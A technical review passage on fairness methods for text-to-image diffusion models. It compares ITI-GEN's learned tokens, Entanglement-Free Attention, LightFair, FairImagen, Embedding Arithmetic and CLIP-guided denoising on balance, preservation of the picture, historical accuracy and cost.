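Changing a named person's gender often contradicts the name, while making a named mountain brighter does not. If a user asks for "a headshot of Marie Curie" and the software uses the "woman" and "man" tokens equally often, half of the resulting prompts will wrongly describe her as a man.

This mistake would improve the usual scores. If the gender tokens work perfectly, half the pictures show a man, so the KL divergence is zero, but half the pictures are wrong. The more reliably the tokens work, the more pictures are wrong. With tokens for six skin tones, of which perhaps one or two fit the person, at least two thirds of the pictures would be wrong.

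A prompt that names a person can still leave some attributes open. Marie Curie could be young or old, smiling or serious, so age and smile tokens might still be useful. Other prompts imply an attribute without naming anybody, as "a Roman senator" implies a man. Whether to use a token therefore depends on both the attribute and the prompt, and equal sampling has no rule for making that choice.

When the prompt states one gender and the token represents the other, it's hard to predict which will appear in the image. Adding the token doesn't change the encoded output of the gender word, but that may not be enough to preserve the stated gender. In the Amsterdam experiment with confounded photographs, glasses tokens that had learned "man" as a proxy feature overrode the tokens for "woman".

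No published study seems to have tested learned tokens on named people, historical groups or prompts that directly contradict the token. The closest tests are the age tokens on "a famous woman" and the mustache token that Zhang and colleagues added to "a headshot of a young man". Both prompts state a gender, but the tokens change attributes that each prompt leaves open.

### Worded interventions and historical accuracy

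*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of this problem. It tests phrases that ask for diversity, rather than learned tokens, on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

They built a benchmark of 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants. A language model proposed the cases and labelled who took part, using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the labels and found about 93% correct. They then prompted the image models to show the faces of representative members of each group, with or without one of two added phrases. The first was a request for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), and the second was a statement that anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of" race or gender.

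A face classifier recorded which of seven racial groups appeared in each picture. The accuracy score is the share of the seven groups that the picture correctly included or left out, so deciding each group by coin flip would score 50% on average. The 11% average loss of accuracy that Wan and colleagues report for the two phrases appears to apply only to DALL-E 3.

The table gives the race results for DALL-E 3. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the "diverse" phrase and the second for "irrespective of". The last column shows the published diversity score converted into the average number of racial groups per picture beyond the historical number.

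| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus groups |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity phrase | 56.6% / 56.4% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% / 62.9% | 1.5 / 1.6 |
| With facts a language model recalls | 66.1% / 60.9% | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% / 69.5% | 1.0 / 1.0 |

The phrases cut DALL-E 3's margin over coin flips by more than half. Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost less, falling from 63.7% to 58.6% with one phrase and 60.8% with another, perhaps because it responds less to such instructions. The gender results list identical scores for the two models under one of the phrases, probably because of a copying error, so the race results are safer to use.

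Retrieved facts more than made up for the loss. A language model used the relevant Wikipedia passages to add instructions to the image prompt about who took part. Prompting it to reason step by step worked less well. In some cases, its output correctly stated that only men were involved but then, because of the diversity phrase, included a plan for adding women.

Wan and colleagues tested these remedies only on DALL-E 3, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 didn't produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts.

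Learned tokens could do more harm than these phrases, because each of ITI-GEN's prompts specifies a particular category, while the phrases ask for diversity without specifying which category to show. If the tokens work as well on "Founding Fathers" as they do on "doctor", about half of those pictures would show women.

Google had a similar problem with Gemini in February 2024 and paused its generation of images of people. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company's tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

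### Possible safeguards

For a prompt that leaves the attribute open, such as "a doctor", the aim is to keep the rest of the picture intact. The simplest option is to train the tokens on that prompt, which takes five minutes and is practical for a website that always asks for doctors. For more general use, ITI-GEN could train on many prompts at once, but it would have to encode all of them in each step. The results from CoRe support training on many prompts. So do those of Shen and colleagues, who trained five tokens on 1,000 occupations and found that they also worked on new ones.

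Limiting the tokens' length might also help. Kim, Park and colleagues found that shortening a token after training partly restores the match with the prompt but can make the subject less recognisable. Shortening an inclusive token could similarly weaken its attribute.

Software could also check a new prompt before generating any images. It would encode "a headshot of a doctor" with and without the tokens and test whether the two encodings are still similar, using ITI-GEN's threshold of 0.8. It could then test whether the difference between the two categories' encodings still points in the same direction as the difference between their reference images. Both checks take a fraction of a second, but nobody seems to have tried them. They would miss any damage that appears only in the encoder's outputs for individual tokens.

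The doctor samples support FairQueue's delayed start as another option for open prompts. It wouldn't stop a token from changing how Marie Curie is depicted, because the method is designed to make the requested category appear even when the token is introduced late.

Some prompts already settle an attribute, so the software must decide before generation whether to use the tokens. A filter that looks for names and gendered words would catch "Marie Curie" and "a woman" but miss "a Roman senator". A language model could decide instead, and the study by Wan and colleagues suggests that it should look up the facts. With the "irrespective of" phrase, accuracy was 60.9% using facts from the model's memory and 69.5% using retrieved facts.

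ITI-GEN suits such a step well because it has a separate prompt for each category. If the lookup finds that a historical group was 80% men, the software can use the "man" tokens for 80% of the pictures. The facts also don't have to go into the image prompt, which avoids the trouble Stable Diffusion had with long text.

The software will sometimes misjudge whether a prompt is settled or open. The user gets false pictures if it adds tokens to a settled prompt, and the model's usual stereotype if it leaves them out of an open one. Leaving the tokens out doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since DALL-E 3 scored only 64.9% on race with no intervention.

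## Entanglement-Free Attention: changing an attribute without adding tokens

A token in the prompt can influence every part of the picture, including parts unrelated to the attribute. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem using the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly draws men from a few racial groups. Two earlier debiasing methods added Black and Indian men but also changed the house, giving some groups run-down homes. Neither method uses inclusive tokens, but ITI-GEN's skin-tone tokens have a similar side effect on clothing.

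Park and colleagues' method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), leaves the user's prompt unchanged. It adds the attribute inside a few of the denoiser's cross-attention layers, using a small trained network to determine where in the image to apply it.

### Adding words inside the denoiser

Ordinary cross-attention uses the prompt tokens' weights at each position to mix their value vectors, V. EFA adds the value vectors of a short phrase such as "a female person", written V_a:

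EFA(z) = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, AP(z)]) · [V, V_a]

Here z is the state of the image at that layer, and the square brackets denote concatenation. AP, the attention predictor, is a network with three convolutional layers. It takes z as input and outputs a score for the phrase at every position, so the score can be high on a face and low on a wall.

Suppose the exponentials of the prompt's scores add up to 4 at some position on the face. If the exponential of the phrase's score is also 4, the phrase gets half the weight there. On the wall, the phrase's exponential might be only 0.04, which gives it about 1% of the weight if the prompt's total is still 4. The weights still add up to one, unlike with FairQueue's amplification.

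For each image, the software picks a category at random with equal probability and uses that category's phrase. Users can change the split without retraining by changing the probabilities, as they can with ITI-GEN's separate prompts.

### Training the predictor

Park and colleagues train only the predictor. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 2,000 images for each category from prompts such as "a female person", and a segmentation tool marks the outline of the person. Each image of a woman then serves two purposes:

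1. With the prompt "a female person", the predictor has nothing to add. A penalty pushes the phrase's weight towards zero everywhere.
2. With the prompt "a male person", the denoiser has to recover the woman despite the prompt, so the predictor has to add "female". A second penalty pushes the phrase's weight towards zero outside the person's outline.

The denoising error in the second case counts only inside the outline:

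L_recon = average of ‖M · (ε − f(x, t, c_male))‖²

M is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere. The full loss adds the two penalties, each with its own weight.

The predictor therefore learns to make a strong correction when the unfinished picture is turning into a man and a weak one when it already shows a woman. Pictures of nurses and doctors get different corrections, which is also the purpose of AITTI's mapping network. Generating new images requires no outlines.

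In EFA, training determines where and how strongly the phrase acts, but the phrase itself consists of ordinary words with a fixed encoding, so its meaning can't drift as a learned token's can.

### Balance and preserved backgrounds

Park and colleagues tested 36 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating 160 images for each and labelling them with CLIP. They measured balance with the deviation ratio, where zero is perfect balance. The ratio is the largest gap between a category's share and an even share, divided by the largest possible gap.

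To measure what stayed the same, they compared each image with the one the plain model makes from the same seed. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the pixels outside the person, and a DINO score compares features of the whole picture, including clothes and equipment. Higher is better for both. These are the gender results:

| Method | Deviation ratio | Typical split | PSNR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
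| Plain model | 0.71 | 86/14 | – | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 80/20 | 21.1 | 0.82 |
| Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.48 | 74/26 | 22.6 | 0.81 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.34 | 67/33 | 21.0 | 0.76 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 63/37 | 17.2 | 0.62 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 53/47 | 32.5 | 0.92 |

EFA has the best balance in the table as well as the highest PSNR, so it does not preserve the background simply by changing very little. Its deviation ratio is about what 160 coin flips per occupation would give. Its PSNR is ten points higher than the runner-up's, which means its squared error outside the person is about a tenth as large. When the prompts also named a setting, such as a hospital for a nurse, EFA's PSNR fell to 29.7, but the next best method reached only 19.3.

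For race, with four categories, EFA reduced the deviation ratio from 0.60 in the plain model, where one group typically made up 70% of the people, to 0.04. It also balanced all eight combinations of gender and race, with a ratio of 0.03, but preserved less of the background (a PSNR of 25.6).

EFA's attention mechanism may not be the main reason for its good balance. Park and colleagues also tested a variant of Concept Algebra, a method that changes the denoiser's noise predictions, that explicitly named "female person" or "male person". Its deviation ratio for gender dropped from 0.59 to 0.02, lower than EFA's, but its PSNR fell to 19.2. Naming a category for each image therefore seems to be enough for balance, at least for gender, and EFA's main advantage is preserving the rest of the picture.

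Removing the outlines lowered PSNR from 32.5 to 29.3, which is still far above the other methods. Removing the penalty for images that already show the attribute lowered it more, to 27.8.

EFA also hardly changes pictures without people. On 14,926 captions of such scenes, the FID between its images and the plain model's was 0.23, compared with 1.92 for the next best method. A lower FID here means the images changed less.

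### An indirect comparison with ITI-GEN

Park and colleagues didn't compare EFA with ITI-GEN or any other inclusive-token method. The closest substitute for that comparison is in *LightFair*, which also used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reports the DINO similarity between each method's pictures and the plain model's. In its gender test, ITI-GEN had the lowest similarity of all the methods at 0.45, compared with 0.56 for AITTI and 0.57 for Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning.

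The fine-tuning method scores 0.57 in one set of results and 0.81 in the other, so the two sets aren't on the same scale. But ITI-GEN scores below that method and EFA scores above it, so EFA very probably preserves more of the original picture than ITI-GEN does. A direct test on the same prompts and seeds would be easy to run.

EFA protects the background better than other details of the person, such as clothes, because the outline covers the whole body and the penalty applies only outside it. The high DINO score suggests that clothes mostly stay the same, and sample images show doctors who keep their stethoscopes. Baldness would be a harder test than gender, race or age, the three attributes in the paper, because the word "bald" may suggest a man, and baldness and gender both apply to the same region of the image. The method also works less well when the original model draws an unclear face.

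### Methods that edit the text embedding

Other methods act earlier, on the encoded prompt, and don't control where in the picture a change appears.

In FairImagen, Fu and colleagues encode prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and build a projection that suppresses the directions in which the groups differ while keeping as much of the remaining meaning as possible. For a new prompt, the software applies the projection and then moves the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt, a random distance along a group's direction. On Stable Diffusion 3, the gender fairness score rose from the plain model's 0.167 to 0.56, meaning that about 28% of the people were of the rarer gender. The race score rose from 0.193 to 0.389, and visual quality fell slightly in both cases.

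The random step is essential. In a separate ablation, replacing it with noise in arbitrary directions lowered the gender score from 0.455 to 0.167. Without the step, faces also became too neutral, and a firefighter's beard disappeared.

Fu and colleagues also tried prompts that imply a man, including "a middle ages blacksmith" and "the King of France". FairImagen still drew mostly men, while hard prompts naming each gender produced some women. Fu and colleagues interpret this as FairImagen preserving the prompt's context. It may also mean that the correction is too weak to overcome a strong association, which would fit the 28% it reaches on ordinary jobs.

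LightFair fine-tunes the text encoder by training 3.7 million added weights. For "doctor", it generates pictures of male and female doctors, averages the CLIP embeddings of each group, and trains the encoder until the text "doctor" is about equally similar to both averages. Image generation uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps and the fine-tuned one for the rest. Across six jobs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the typical gender split improved from about 87/13 to 65/35. ITI-GEN and AITTI both reached about 70/30 in the same test.

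Hou and colleagues' objection to Fair Mapping, that equal distance doesn't mean equal chance, also applies to LightFair. LightFair includes a proof that equal distance and equal chance are equivalent, but the proof assumes that distance alone determines the chance. The remaining 65/35 split suggests that this assumption is only partly true, or that training doesn't quite equalise the distances. The method doesn't make people look more androgynous. A classifier was unsure of the gender in 5 of 100 pictures of doctors, compared with 6 for the plain model.

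*Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) requires no training. It subtracts the pooled embedding of "doctor" from that of "female doctor", repeats this for ten professions, and averages the differences to get a direction for "female". It then adds a randomly chosen direction to the pooled embedding of each new prompt. Normalised entropy measures balance, and is 1 for an even split and 0 when every image falls in one category. For mechanics on FLUX.1-dev, it rose from 0.08 to 0.99 for gender and from 0.08 to 0.93 for race. A score for whether the person still looked like a mechanic fell only from 0.64 to 0.60.

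The result was weaker for nurses, whose gender entropy reached 0.68, or a split of about 82/18. Every job used the same strength of change, 1.25. In another test, the model began to draw male nurses only at about 1.5, but it drew female carpenters at 0.75. Above 3, the profession began to disappear from the pictures. A single strength therefore can't suit every job, a problem that EFA's predictor addresses.

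Sambandham and Schön also found that the directions overlap. For example, those for "male" and "female" are similar, perhaps because both also include the meaning "person". Adding separate directions for race and gender still gave nearly the same result as using one direction for the combination, which somewhat supports ITI-GEN's practice of adding tokens.

### When to intervene

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) adjusts the embedding while the image is being generated. At intervals, the method estimates the finished image, uses CLIP to compare it with "a male person" and "a female person", and changes the embedding to bring the image closer to the chosen category. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the typical gender split improved from about 93/7 to 63/37. The paper reports better fairness than existing training-free methods,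 but that comparison does not cover learned tokens.

Entanglement-Free Attention and LightFair both start acting soon after generation begins, as FairQueue's tokens do, but they disagree about which steps determine demographic attributes. Kim and colleagues argue that the early steps largely do, while LightFair's analysis points to the later ones. These positions are closer than they sound, because Kim and colleagues skip the very first steps, when the estimated picture is still too noisy, and LightFair's own tests show that a late switch hardly improves balance because the attributes have already formed.

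### What each method needs

| Method | What defines a category | Training images | Where the software intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-GEN | Reference images | 25 per category | Text encoder's input |
| EFA | Words | 2,000 generated per category | Cross-attention layers |
| LightFair | Words and generated images | Generated during training | Text encoder's weights |
| FairImagen | Labelled prompts | None | Text encoder's output |
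| Embedding Arithmetic | Words | None | Pooled embedding |
| CLIP-guided denoising | Words | None | Embedding, during denoising |

None of these methods works with a commercial service that accepts only text. ITI-GEN and the two methods that edit finished embeddings need the least access because they don't change the model's weights or layers. CLIP-guided denoising also must calculate gradients for every image it generates.

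Learned tokens add far less to the model than the other trained methods do. The version of EFA for gender, race and age adds about 100 million parameters, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each, and lengthens generation from 3.69 to 3.98 seconds. ITI-GEN's tokens for the same eight categories would take up about 74 kilobytes. EFA also trains on every combination of categories, with 1,000 generated images for each, so its image set grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

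Reference images matter most for the six skin tones. The other five methods all rely on words at some point, and their experiments use three to five named racial groups instead of skin tones. LightFair comes closest to avoiding words, because photographs of each tone could supply the averages for its main loss. But its loss for equal quality compares the images with prompts that name the category, and the paper calls continuous and user-defined attributes an open challenge.

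ITI-GEN's learned prompts could serve as EFA's phrases for the six skin tones, as they could serve as AITTI's anchors, but either method might inherit proxy features from the prompts. In EFA, the predictor would keep those features from affecting the background, though the outline wouldn't keep them from affecting clothing.

Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that the compressed image space discards fine details such as specific skin tones. If it does, changing the prompt or the attention could not restore them.

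### Newer models and other text encoders

EFA's published results all come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while CLIP-guided denoising has results on version 2.1. Like FairQueue's amplification, EFA would need adapting to Stable Diffusion 3's joint attention layers.

The other embedding methods have been tested on newer models. FairImagen ran on Stable Diffusion 3, and variants that used T5 or OpenCLIP instead of CLIP gave nearly the same gender scores (0.572 and 0.573). Embedding Arithmetic ran on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, both from 2024. In LightFair's preliminary test on a transformer-based version of Stable Diffusion, the gender bias score fell from 0.33 to 0.29, a change small enough to be due to chance.

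Inclusive tokens have been tried on other text encoders at least twice. AITTI tested its tokens on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder has 340 million parameters, compared with 123 million in version 1.5. Fu and colleagues tested their versions of ITI-GEN and FairQueue on Stable Diffusion 3, where results were more encouraging for age than for gender and race. With three age groups, the fairness score was 0.165 for the plain model, 0.17 with ITI-GEN, 0.21 with hard prompts and 0.318 with FairQueue. Learned tokens can apparently still outperform hard prompts on a newer model, at least for one attribute.

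T5 is a more basic obstacle for ITI-GEN because the direction alignment loss compares texts with images in a shared space, and T5 has no matching image encoder. In a model that uses both CLIP and T5, ITI-GEN can therefore train tokens only for CLIP. A denoising loss like AITTI's could train tokens for T5, but more slowly.

FLUX.1-dev may suit ITI-GEN's tokens better than it appears to. It uses the same CLIP text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but takes only the pooled embedding from it, while T5 supplies the detailed description. ITI-GEN's losses also act on a single vector for the whole prompt. They don't constrain CLIP's separate token outputs, but FLUX.1-dev doesn't pass those outputs to the denoiser. Embedding Arithmetic has shown that changing the pooled embedding can change a person's gender and race. One test would be to add ITI-GEN's skin-tone tokens to the CLIP prompt, leave the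 T5 prompt unchanged, and count the skin tones in the resulting images.
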